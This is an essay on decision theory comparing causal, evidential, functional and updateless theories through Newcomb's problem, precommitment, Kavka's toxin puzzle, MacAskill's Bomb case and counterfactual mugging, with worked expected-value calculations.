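They also argue that CDT has the same problem. In a deterministic world, an agent can perform only one act, so a causal decision theorist who compares several acts is also imagining impossibilities. On their account, he imagines his body taking one box while his decision function returns "two boxes". Schwarz denies this. He says that when he considers taking one box, he imagines his decision function returning "one box" while the contents of the boxes are as they are. That situation conflicts with the predictor's record, but unless the predictor is infallible, it doesn't conflict with any law of mathematics.

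Even with a theory of counterpossible suppositions, the agent would still have to know which things depend on her function. The philosopher William MacAskill has objected that there may be no fact about which function a physical process computes, since that depends on how we interpret the process. Three predictors could each be right 99% of the time but use different methods. The first runs an exact simulation of the agent, the second has learned from experience how people like her tend to reason, and the third relies on a gene that is common among people who take one box. A functional decision theorist takes one box with the first predictor and both boxes with the third, since the gene resembles the smoking lesion. The theory gives no clear answer for the second.

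She could easily handle ordinary uncertainty about whether the forecast depends on her function by giving that dependence a probability d and otherwise treating the forecast as fixed. One-boxing gains $979,000 if the forecast depends on her function and loses $1,000 if it doesn't, so she should take one box whenever d is more than 1 in 980. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it. MacAskill's objection is harder to answer, because if there is no fact about whether the predictor computes her function, d isn't the probability of anything. Sjölander's structural equations don't solve this problem either, since whoever writes them down must already have decided what the forecast depends on.

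*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* suggests settling for updateless EDT. An agent who follows this theory never has to suppose anything impossible. She needs to know only how decision rules correlate with payoffs, which she could learn by watching similar agents. The paper finds that the theory seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion. The theory is also close to Schwarz's suggestion that the agent suppose she is a certain kind of person. She would still pay the driver and refuse both blackmailers without binding herself. But she would do so because having such a policy is good news, which is a way of reasoning that FDT's defenders had hoped to avoid.

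## Whether an act is rational because it was rational to bind oneself to it

Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists largely agree about what an agent should want to have bound herself to do before a predictor studies her. In the transparent Newcomb problem, they all think it best to be someone who will leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. They disagree about an agent who never bound herself and is now looking at two full boxes. One argument says that she too should leave the $1,000. With A standing for the later act, it goes like this:

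1. Before the prediction, it is rational to bind oneself to do A.
2. Binding oneself to do A only makes it certain that one will do A.
3. If it is rational to make an act certain, the act is rational when the time comes.
4. So A is rational when the time comes, even for someone who never bound herself.

Everyone in this debate accepts that early binding can be rational. Causal decision theorists deny premise 2. A contract signed on Monday guarantees Wednesday's act, but the only reason to sign it is that it also influences Tuesday's forecast, and the act comes too late to influence that. An evidential decision theorist who can already see the million objects on different grounds. Signing the contract was evidence that the million would be there, but leaving the $1,000 now gives her no new evidence. Derek Parfit denied premise 3. Functional decision theorists accept the conclusion wherever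 the payoff depends on what the agent does. On their view, the forecast depends on the output of the agent's decision function, so the unbound act matters to the forecast as much as the contract would have.

### The argument from precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving the $1,000 on the grounds that followers of causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) would both commit to leaving it if they had advance notice. If that commitment is rational, they say, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had made it. They add that real commitments take foresight and can cost money, which makes them "inelegant, expensive, and impractical" as a general way of getting good results.

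A causal decision theorist can agree with nearly all of this. She would like to be an agent who predictably leaves the $1,000, without having to pay for a contract. The cost of contracts is a reason to want that disposition, but she already agrees that it is worth having.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the argument from precommitment gets its "teeth" from the argument that followers of functional decision theory (FDT) end up with more utility. If binding oneself were important for getting more utility, they would plausibly endorse binding instead. So the argument from precommitment is unlikely to persuade a two-boxer who already has an answer to "why ain'cha rich?"

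### Theories that recommend themselves

Yudkowsky and Soares also frame the point as a test: we should expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. The demand that a theory recommend itself goes back at least to Brian Skyrms's 1982 work. Its appeal is obvious, since a client has some reason to doubt a financial adviser who tells her to hire someone else.

CDT fails the test, because its followers would replace it with son-of-CDT. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess accepts this result, as did James Joyce in a 2015 conversation. Both hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of choice endorses.

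But every theory fails the test in some case. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes FDT. FDT itself would then recommend believing something else. The same is true of any theory that judges the adoption of a rule by its results, since someone could always punish people for using that theory. If a single failure were enough to refute a theory, no theory of this kind would survive.

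Defenders of FDT therefore apply the test only to fair problems, where the outcome depends on what people do and not on how they decide. But as the previous section explained, nobody has defined fairness independently of the dispute.

Stability under reflection is also too easy a test to pass. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a rule of always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. Someone who follows this rule and has to choose between "keep my rule" and "replace my rule" will keep it, so the rule passes the test even though it is terrible in almost every other respect.

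CDT's own calculations favour a different rule, which may still seem embarrassing because CDT, unlike the alphabetical rule, is supposed to be good at getting people what they want. A causal decision theorist will say that installing a rule and following it later are different acts, so she can consistently approve of one and not the other. To call this a failure, a critic has to assume that a rule and the acts it produces must be approved or rejected together, which is very close to premise 3.

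Yudkowsky and Soares try to make the separation look strange by asking what we would want for a beloved daughter. They argue that everyone should be glad if she follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants, and that it would be odd to hide textbooks on the "correct" theory from her because learning it might make her do worse. The philosopher William MacAskill answers in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that his hopes would depend on what he knew. If his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. If long-dead predictors had filled some boxes and he didn't know what was inside, he would hope that she follows EDT or FDT. If he knew the contents and she didn't, he would hope that she follows CDT. If people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, he would hope that she follows any other theory.

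A defender of FDT might answer that the daughter has to choose without knowing what her father knows. That is true, so the thought experiment shows how good it would be to hear certain news about her, not which box she should take.

### Rewards for irrationality

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard reply to the "why ain'cha rich?" objection to two-boxing in 1978. They wrote that if a good predictor richly rewards predictable irrationality, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis added in 1981 that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose.

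Joyce gave the reply its fullest form in 1999. In his example, Irene, who took one box and is now rich, asks Rachel, who took both, why she didn't take just one. Rachel answers that the predictor expected her to take both, so her opaque box was empty, and taking it alone would have left her with nothing. She can admit that she envies Irene, and even that she would have made herself more like Irene if she had heard about the game in time. Neither admission commits her to thinking she should have left the $1,000.

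Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers." Even if agents can't choose which decision procedure they run, they can choose what they do, and they need only predictably take one box to get the million.

This reply answers the comparison with mind-policing. A causal decision theorist who signed a contract on Monday gets the million while remaining a causal decision theorist, which she could not do if the predictor were punishing people for their theory. The reply works less well against Gibbard and Harper. Suppose a predictor has already paid $1,000,000 to everyone she expected to burn a $1,000 note this afternoon. This predictor also responds only to an act, but that does not settle whether it makes sense to burn the note once the money has arrived, which is the same question as whether to leave the transparent box.

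Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument about the burden of proof. We already know that the alphabetical rule gives bad advice elsewhere, so we can dismiss its success in a problem designed to reward it. They think we can dismiss EDT's success too, because EDT gives bad advice in the smoking lesion problem. To dismiss FDT's winnings, a critic needs another problem in which FDT gives plainly bad advice. Otherwise, the objection that the predictor rewards irrationality just assumes that one-boxing is irrational. MacAskill's Bomb case, described below, is meant to be such a problem.

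### Making oneself irrational for a while

Parfit attacked premise 3 with a case that has no predictor. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), an armed robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold, threatening to shoot the man's children one by one unless he hands it over. The police are on their way but won't arrive for at least fifteen minutes. Even if the man gives up the gold, the robber may well kill him and his children to stop them from helping the police identify him.

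Parfit described a case he called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", in which a robber tries to force a man to open a safe. The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he swallows it before the robber can stop him. Soon he is asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats and torture can no longer induce him to open the safe, so the robber's best option is to run. Parfit named the case after the economist Thomas Schelling, who had pointed out that being visibly rational can be a disadvantage in a conflict.

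It was rational for the man to take the drug, but irrational for him to beg a gunman to shoot his children, even though he could foresee that the drug would make him do things like that. Parfit called this *rational irrationality*. It refutes premise 3 as stated, because an irrational act can be a by-product of a state that is worth being in.

It is less clear how much this helps a two-boxer. The man benefits from being someone who cannot respond to threats, and his ravings are only symptoms of that, unlike his keeping the safe shut. If the robber could read his mind, a functional decision theorist would keep it shut while sober, reasoning that the robber would have foreseen this and stayed away or left. He might still need the drug to convince a robber who can't read minds. So a defender of FDT can give up the general premise and keep a narrower one, that an act is rational if it was rational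 to make it certain *and* the benefit depended on that act. The narrower premise still supports one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor considers only the act.

MacAskill would resist even the narrower premise. He thinks people should evaluate acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own expected utility, and he calls the causal version of this view *global CDT*. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may be the right act even though the right character to have is a cooperative one, because other people can often tell what sort of person they are dealing with. He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational, when he thinks a rational disposition is producing an irrational act.

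He also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares compare unlike things. They mostly ask which theory would serve an agent best if she ran it over her lifetime, whereas CDT and EDT are meant to identify which acts are right. He would reject all three theories as procedures to run, because no human brain could do the calculations at every moment, and he himself gets by on rules of thumb.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

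David Gauthier took the other side, arguing that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that is rational to have. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasts two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever is best for herself at each choice. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as she gains from the arrangement, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser.

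Which disposition pays better depends on how well people can read each other. Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being the victim. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. If two of them recognise each other with probability p, and a straightforward maximiser deceives one of them with probability q, the expected payoffs are:

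Constrained maximiser: 1 + 0.5p − 0.5q

Straightforward maximiser: 1 + q

The constrained maximiser does better than the straightforward maximiser when p is more than three times q. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.1, she expects 1.35 and the straightforward maximiser expects 1.10. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, she expects 1.15 and the straightforward maximiser expects 1.30, so she would do better to become straightforward.

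Gauthier concluded that where the constrained disposition is advantageous, cooperating is itself rational, even though defecting would benefit the agent more once the other person has been deceived. In 1984 he applied the same reasoning to threats, arguing that if it is rational to adopt a policy of nuclear retaliation, it is rational to retaliate when deterrence has failed. Many readers found this conclusion hard to believe, and it shows how demanding premise 3 can be.

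Gauthier had retreated from his earlier position by 1994, when he published "Assure and Threaten". His new test was whether an agent does better by making a commitment *and carrying it out* than she would have done by never making it. Someone who gives an honest assurance, gets help in return and then repays it is better off than if she had offered nothing, so she should repay. But someone whose threat has failed would be worse off carrying it out than if she had never made it, so she should let it drop.

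The hitchhiker in the desert passes this test, because paying the driver $1,000 is much better than never having made the promise and dying. But an agent with a policy of refusing blackmail fails it if a demand arrives by mistake. She could pay $1,000 and be no worse off than someone with no policy, whereas refusing costs her $1,000,000. Under Gauthier's revised test, she should therefore pay, and a blackmailer who can foresee that will have no reason to leave her alone. Gauthier avoids the dreadful cases by giving up much of the protection that made such policies attractive.

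### An intention worth a million dollars

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you receive $1,000,000 if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon, whether or not you then drink it. Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the day of illness it would cause.

| | Drink in the afternoon | Don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to drink at midnight | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Did not intend to drink | −$10,000 | $0 |

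Drinking costs $10,000 in either row, just as leaving the transparent box costs $1,000 in either column of Newcomb's problem. Kavka concluded that a rational person who sees this will find it very hard to win the money.

Kavka's rules exclude outside incentives, but suppose you could sign a contract to forfeit $50,000 unless you drink. You would then have a reason to drink, so you could sincerely intend to, and you would end up with $990,000. Signing is plainly rational, but Premise 2 is plainly false here. The contract is valuable because it lets you form an intention at midnight, and drinking is a drawback that comes with it. If a clerk's error you hadn't foreseen voided the contract at noon, you would keep the million and pour the toxin away. A predictor who paid for the drinking itself, and who foresaw the error, would have paid you nothing.

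Gauthier's test instead implies that you should drink, because intending to drink and then drinking leaves you $990,000 better off than never having intended to. He can add that the top right-hand cell of the table isn't available to someone who deliberates honestly, because a person who plans not to drink doesn't intend to drink.

Functional decision theory leads to the same act, provided that your intention tonight depends enough on what you will decide tomorrow. Suppose that if your decision function returns "don't drink" for tomorrow afternoon, you will foresee this tonight with probability s and fail to form the intention. Drinking is then worth $990,000 and not drinking is worth (1 − s) × $1,000,000, so you should drink whenever s is above 1%. If you could reliably deceive yourself tonight, s would be close to zero and you should not drink.

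Kavka treats tomorrow's act as a separate question, which you will settle when the money no longer depends on it, while the one-boxers treat tonight's intention as already dependent on the answer. Gauthier and functional decision theorists therefore avoid the difficulty that Burgess's resolution faced. But an agent does not show that drinking is rational merely by showing that it would be convenient for her to think so.

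### The Bomb case

MacAskill designed his main counterexample to FDT to make the later act as bad as possible. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her choice and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor left a note saying that the simulation took Right and the bomb is in Left. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

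Suppose, as in the hitchhiker's problem, that dying is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A policy of taking Right when she sees the bomb costs her $100. A policy of taking Left costs her nothing unless the predictor errs, so its expected cost is $1,000,000 divided by a trillion trillion, or a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar. Taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing $100 trillion trillion.

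Before the simulation, both a causal and an evidential decision theorist would pay almost $100 to bind themselves to Left. Most people accept much larger risks of death to save much less money. Premise 1 is therefore true of the Bomb case, and under FDT so is the conclusion that the agent should take the box even though she can see the bomb in it.

MacAskill thinks this violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a principle he thinks any theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent in this case is certain that Left means burning and that Right means losing $100. MacAskill answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything by saying that a principle about near-certainty would do just as well.

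| Act, for an agent who never bound herself | CDT | Gauthier's test of 1994 | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the driver once in the city | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drink the toxin | No | Yes | Yes, unless she can deceive herself |
| Refuse a blackmail demand that has arrived | No | No | Yes, if mistaken demands are rare |
| Take the box with the bomb | No | No | Yes |

### What the defenders say about the bomb

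Abram Demski, replying below MacAskill's post, defends taking Left using updateless decision theory, which he considers a clearer statement of the idea behind FDT. Under this theory, an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior beliefs, which here is to take Left. MacAskill describes the problem from the view of someone who has already seen the bomb, but his description includes a failure rate, which implies that things could have gone otherwise. Demski thinks a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that agents should be judged by how they do across all the outcomes this procedure could produce. In a trillion trillion runs of MacAskill's procedure with agents who take Left, on average one agent burns and the rest each save $100.

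MacAskill had already objected to this standard. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He says that avocado is the better choice by your earlier beliefs, and that this is absurd. Demski replies that the best policy by your earlier beliefs is to eat whichever you turn out to like. This answers the sandwich example, because in ordinary cases the best policy to choose in advance is to use what you learn. The best policy departs from that only when something else, such as a predictor, responds to how you would use what you learn.

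The bomb is such a case, and Demski's reply doesn't remove the discomfort. MacAskill can agree that Left is the better policy and that agents who have it do better on average. But he is asking what the unlucky agent should do, and she gains nothing from the good fortune of agents who may not exist. Game theorists have a similar dispute about threats. Many of them accept a plan only if each part would still be best for the player who had to carry it out, which rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) argues that predictors who forecast what people would do in other circumstances turn decision problems into games of this kind. It treats the Bomb case as the old question of whether to pay a blackmailer "dressed up in predictor garb". This explains why FDT can look irrational in an unlikely branch, but doesn't settle whether it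 is irrational there.

Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If she sees that Left is empty, she will take it, and the real agent can safely adopt the policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. FDT would then agree with everyone else that she should take Right when she sees the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) fixes this with a version called Bomb*, in which the predictor forecasts what the agent will do on seeing a bomb in Left. In this version, taking Right covers her living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up, instead of costing her $100.

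Simulation also creates a problem for causal decision theorists. Suppose the simulated agent sees a bomb and cares about the real agent's money and life. An agent who sees a bomb may then be the simulation, in which case taking Left saves the real agent $100. If she expects to take Right, the real agent will also face a bomb, so she thinks she is about equally likely to be either one, and the risk of burning makes Right the better act. If she expects to take Left, a real agent would almost never see a bomb, so she should be nearly certain that she is the simulation, and Left is better. CDT therefore permits either choice if we count possible selves as Cooper and colleagues do. Someone who finds Left absurd should probably reject that way of counting, or deny that the forecast came from a simulation anything like the agent, and Bomb* doesn't mention a simulation.

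Part of the horror may come from the case requiring more confidence in the predictor than any real person could have. Anyone who saw the bomb and knew that she was about to take Left ought to suspect that she was wrong about the predictor. If she had earlier thought there was even a 1 in 5,000 chance of a bomb in Left whatever she did, a policy of taking Left would have an expected cost of about $200, and under FDT she should pay the $100. The case therefore requires her to have given that possibility almost no weight.

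Bentham's Bulldog has an example that doesn't depend on a very unlikely error. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates each person and wakes only those it predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. If waking up is worth $1,000,000 and the leg $100,000, someone who will cut off the leg can expect $899,100, while someone who won't can expect $1,000. FDT therefore recommends cutting off the leg, and in this example nearly everyone who follows FDT will have to do so.

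This case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the fare, except that nobody has been promised the leg or would receive it. If people would pay the driver but keep the leg, they may be paying because of the promise, and Parfit's hitchhiker supports FDT less than it seems to.

### Schwarz and his correspondents

Schwarz makes the same complaint with a less gruesome example. Suppose you can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. He thinks you should obviously pay. FDT may tell you to refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since you have already been blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He calls the recommendation "insane", but grants that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

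In 2022 a reader objected that Schwarz had FDT wrong. If the blackmailer sometimes makes demands regardless of the victim's character, the reader argued, FDT will recommend paying a small enough sum. The claim about small sums is correct, as the earlier blackmail figures showed. If ruin would cost $1,000,000, refusing a $1 demand is the better policy only when fewer than one refuser in a million gets a demand anyway. Schwarz answered that he needs only one possible blackmailer who targets refusers that rarely. His example survives, but it requires a far better predictor than a reader of the original story would imagine.

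The same correspondent compared thought experiments to the unit tests that programmers run on their code. Each problem takes a strategy as input and returns a score, and a theory passes if its strategy gets the highest score. On this view, it doesn't matter if the problems are contrived. He claimed that only FDT passes them all. Schwarz replied that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his own standard FDT fails every test in his post.

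In 2019 he had agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but said he would rather ask which theory gives better results in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. CDT usually wins by that measure. The blackmail victim loses only a dollar, and the agent with two full boxes gets an extra $1,000. But this measure holds people's situation fixed and compares what they could do in it, which is how a causal decision theorist already compares acts. Demski's measure scores policies by the prior, as an updateless agent does. Each measure favours the theory it resembles, so neither is a neutral test.

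A case that Schwarz worked out with a reader in 2020 has the structure of the transparent Newcomb problem without the large prizes. On Monday, Alice gives Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she had worked out what FDT would tell him to do on Friday, and would have given him only $10 if the answer had been to keep the money. According to FDT, Fred should return the $9 even though the $20 is already in his wallet, because returning it leaves him with $11 and keeping it leaves him with $10. The smaller sums make it easier to feel the pull of simply keeping what one has.

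Defenders of FDT have done better against *Procreation*, Schwarz's case of a man who must decide whether to have children and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* objects that the case unfairly gives followers of the two theories different problems. Only the follower of FDT risks his own existence by deciding against children, because the CDT follower's father followed FDT whatever his son does. The post proposes that each man's father should have followed the same theory as his son. On the values used earlier, the follower of CDT would then have only a 10% chance of existing and an expected value of 10, against about 20 for the follower of FDT.

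Two-boxers might think they can make the same complaint, since they face emptier boxes than one-boxers do, but the cases are not quite alike. In Newcomb's problem the boxes differ because the predictor expected the two agents to act differently, whereas in Schwarz's version of *Procreation* the father follows FDT by stipulation, whatever the son decides. That is a reason to prefer the revised version as a comparison of theories, but it doesn't help a man who knows that he exists decide whether to make himself miserable.

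### Keeping a commitment without calling it rational

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes to settle the dispute by asking readers to make a "great commitment", now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to do. Someone who has made it will pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer, as FDT recommends. She needn't claim that paying is rational once she is in the city. She pays because she is now the kind of person who does, much as someone gets up early because she told herself to the night before. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study how to make one's future self irrational in useful ways. The author thinks this framing settles much of the dispute but prefers the FDT view.

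This is close to Parfit's view and to MacAskill's global CDT. The post's objection to global CDT is that people form dispositions and rules with particular situations in mind, so these will fail them in situations they never imagined. But someone who has made the great commitment can work out, in each new situation, what she would have wanted to commit to.

The proposal is less neutral than it looks, because it matters when one makes the commitment and by whose standards. A causal decision theorist who makes it today has no reason to extend it to forecasts already made, so she would be adopting son-of-CDT. The post replies that no one has been predicting people accurately enough for this to matter. That is a fair reply for human beings, but it is less convincing in Bomb*, where the predictor is long dead and may have made the forecast before she made any commitment.

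The difficulty that Kavka found also arises here. In the post's retelling of Bomb*, the agent weeps, reaches for the box of glitter, finds that she can't betray her past self, and burns. The post says that whether anyone could really keep a commitment in such circumstances is an empirical question. The answer matters a good deal because the predictor will fill the boxes according to what she would do, not what she has promised herself. If she would take the glitter when the time came, she never had the commitment, and she was always going to have to clean up the glitter.

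## What a commitment costs when beliefs are incomplete or wrong

An agent who reliably keeps her commitments also keeps the bad ones, and even a good one has a price. The contract described earlier, which fines a causal decision theorist for taking both boxes, costs $300,000. Against a 99% accurate predictor, binding herself raises her expected winnings by $979,000, so the contract is worth buying. At that price, though, it is only worth buying if the predictor is right more than about 65% of the time, whereas a free contract would require only slightly more than 50%. If she has to buy the contract before she knows whether she will ever play, she must also think she has at least a 31% chance of playing for the purchase to be worthwhile, even against the 99% accurate predictor.

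To benefit from binding herself, an agent also has to hear about the game in time and know what the predictor rewards. Binding also removes options. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the option she gives up is worth only $1,000, but it may be worth nearly $1 million if she has misjudged the predictor.

### A predictor who rewards two-boxing

Suppose some predictors are reversed: they fill the opaque box if and only if they expect the agent to take *both* boxes. Both kinds are 99% accurate. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes unless she has bound herself to take one, so her expected payoffs are:

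| | Normal predictor | Reversed predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Bound to take one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Unbound, takes both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 |
| Value of binding | +$979,000 | −$981,000 |

If s is the probability that she will meet a reversed predictor, binding is worth

(1 − s) × $979,000 − s × $981,000 = $979,000 − s × $1,960,000

This is positive when s is below about 0.4995. At s = 0.1, binding is still worth $783,000. At s = 0.5, it is worth −$1,000, because the effects of the two kinds of predictor cancel out and she just loses the $1,000 in the transparent box.

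Someone who has considered reversed predictors will probably think they are much rarer than that, and can bind herself with confidence. Someone who has never thought of them will also bind herself, because she calculates that doing so is worth the full $979,000. She will get the same answer even if most predictors are reversed.

### Commitments with conditions

The agent could instead commit to taking one box only if the predictor is normal. Meacham allows for this kind of partial binding. If she meets a reversed predictor, she takes both boxes, as she would have done without the commitment. The conditional commitment is worth (1 − s) × $979,000. At s = 0.25, that is $734,250, compared with $489,000 for the unconditional one.

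This assumes that she can tell which predictor she is facing. Suppose she has to rely on a sign that is right 90% of the time, and that the predictors foresee how she will respond to it. At s = 0.25, the conditional commitment is then worth $636,300 and recovers about 60% of what the unconditional one loses. If fewer than about one predictor in ten is reversed, she should ignore the sign, because most "reversed" signs will be wrong.

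She must also think of the condition beforehand. A broad clause, such as "take one box whenever the predictor rewards it", would cover reversed predictors even if she hadn't imagined them, but it leaves more for her to interpret later. Once the boxes are filled, a causal decision theorist can argue that nothing she does now will be rewarded, so the clause doesn't apply, and a good predictor will have foreseen that argument.

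### Counterfactual mugging

Conditions are less useful when an agent's payoff depends on what she would have done in a situation that never arises. The best-known example is from *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post by Nesov (2009). A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. After the toss, Omega explains all this to her, tells her the coin landed tails, and asks for the money.

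In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays her $10,000 if it predicted that she would pay on tails. If Omega always predicts correctly, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If Omega is right with probability r, binding herself to pay is worth (2r − 1) × $5,000 − $50 more than refusing, which is positive when r is above 50.5%. Once the coin has landed tails, paying is a sure loss of $100. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if she refuses Omega.

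Nesov then rules out the contract by having the agent learn of the game only when she hears the result. He also removes some easy reasons for paying. She will never meet Omega again, and few versions of her in parallel worlds collect the $10,000, because the coin is deterministic and lands tails in nearly all of those worlds.

Neither a causal nor an evidential decision theorist pays, since paying neither causes a good outcome nor is evidence of one. A functional decision theorist who chooses policies pays, because she doesn't hold the result of the toss fixed when she compares responses.

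As a commenter on Nesov's post points out, the $4,950 is correct only if Omega's decision to offer the bet does not depend on advance knowledge of the coin toss. If Omega plays only when it knows the coin will land tails, a policy of paying never earns anything.

### Arguments over the hundred dollars

One argument for paying Omega is an analogy with repaying a friend. A company is selling its last two lottery tickets for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would pay him, even though they never agreed to the purchase and the ticket is now worthless. But Bob spent his own money on your behalf and you will want his help again, whereas Omega spent nothing and will never return. The story also doesn't specify whether Bob would have kept the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid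 him.

Another commenter, who worked on AI systems that remain stable when they modify themselves, argued that any agent who refuses to pay Omega will rewrite herself to pay in situations like this. That is true only of future games, because an agent who has just heard "tails" can rewrite herself to pay in all of those and still keep her $100 in this one.

A variant called the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma* makes a better case for paying. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paed had the coin landed the other way. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 on either result, while one who never pays gets nothing. But the prize depends on what the agent would have done on the other result, so once she has seen the coin, paying can't affect it. An agent who updates on the coin therefore refuses, and ends up poorer than one who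 pays, whichever way it lands. The variant shows that taking account of a situation that didn't arise can benefit the agent in the actual one. It doesn't settle the original game, in which an agent who pays on tails gets nothing back.

Those who refuse to pay say that the agent now knows something her earlier self didn't. One of them would have agreed to the deal before the toss, when the chances were even, but once he knew the result, he saw no reason to honour a deal he had never made. On this view, Omega's game rewards committing before the toss, and committing afterwards is a different act with a different value.

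Another objection uses a reversed predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the probability that an agent will meet No-mega rather than Omega. A policy of paying Omega has an expected value of (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing has an expected value of p × $10,000, so the agent should bind herself to pay only if p is below about 0.331. Limiting the commitment to the exact situation Nesov describes doesn't help, because No-mega bases the reward on what she would do in that same situation and never offers her a separate choice in which she could commit to act differently.

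Several commenters replied that Omega is standing in front of her, so she can forget about No-mega. But it isn't clear that someone who pays can give this answer. She ignores the fact that the coin landed tails because she learned it too late. She also learned at some point that she would meet Omega and not No-mega, and she needs a reason to use that fact while ignoring the coin result.

### The standpoint from which to judge a policy

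A commenter who favoured paying proposed a rule: do whatever your past self would have committed to, given perfect knowledge and your present preferences. He quickly saw that with perfect knowledge, his past self would have known the coin would land tails and would have committed to refusing. So he asked instead whether his past self could have learned some true fact that would have made him commit to paying. But learning that the coin would land tails, which is also a true fact, would have made him commit to keeping the money.

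The rule therefore has to specify which beliefs the agent should use. The main candidates give different results:

| Beliefs used to judge the policy | Response when Omega asks for the $100 |
|---|---|
| Her present beliefs | Refuse, but commit to paying in future games |
| Her present beliefs without the result of the toss | Pay |
| Her first beliefs | Pay if she then thought No-mega less than about half as likely as Omega |
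| The beliefs an ideal agent would have without evidence | Depends on how likely such an agent would think Omega and No-mega |

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a version of the view in the top row in 2007, two years before Nesov's post, and credited it to Josh von Korff, a physics student. On this view, an agent should plan all her future decisions to maximise her expected utility *right now*, then stick to the plan. An agent who can bind herself at any time can achieve the same thing, and she risks only losses that she thinks worth risking when she makes the plan. But her response to Omega then depends on whether she happened to adopt the plan before or after she heard about the coin.

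Most people who say they would pay seem to be using the beliefs in the second row. They forget how the coin landed but remember everything else, including that Omega is honest and No-mega is a joke. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) observes that the problem doesn't supply these beliefs. Omega has told the agent that the coin landed tails, and readers then construct an earlier state in which heads and tails were equally likely. This is easy with a coin, but in real life an agent would have to decide which of the thousands of things she has learned should be set aside, like the toss, and which should be kept, like Omega's honesty.

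Using her actual first beliefs would avoid that decision but make her choice depend on an accident of her history. If an agent came into existence certain that the coin would land tails, her first beliefs would give her no reason to pay. Meacham prefers ideal initial beliefs partly because he finds such dependence arbitrary. But people disagree about what an agent with no evidence ought to believe, especially about beings like Omega.

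*Coherent Care*, another LessWrong post, rejects the view that updateless theories are compatible with causal and evidential theories because they answer different questions, the first about the best policy and the others about the best act. It associates this view with MacAskill, among others. Distinguishing the questions makes the debate clearer, but the agent still has to decide whether to hand over her $100.

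### A mathematical coin

Suppose Omega uses a distant binary digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is 1, Omega gives her $10,000, provided she would have paid on 0. Before she works out the digit, both values seem equally likely to her, so binding herself to pay is again worth $4,950. Omega must choose which digit to use without regard to its value, which matters even more here than with a coin because a good mathematician could look up the value.

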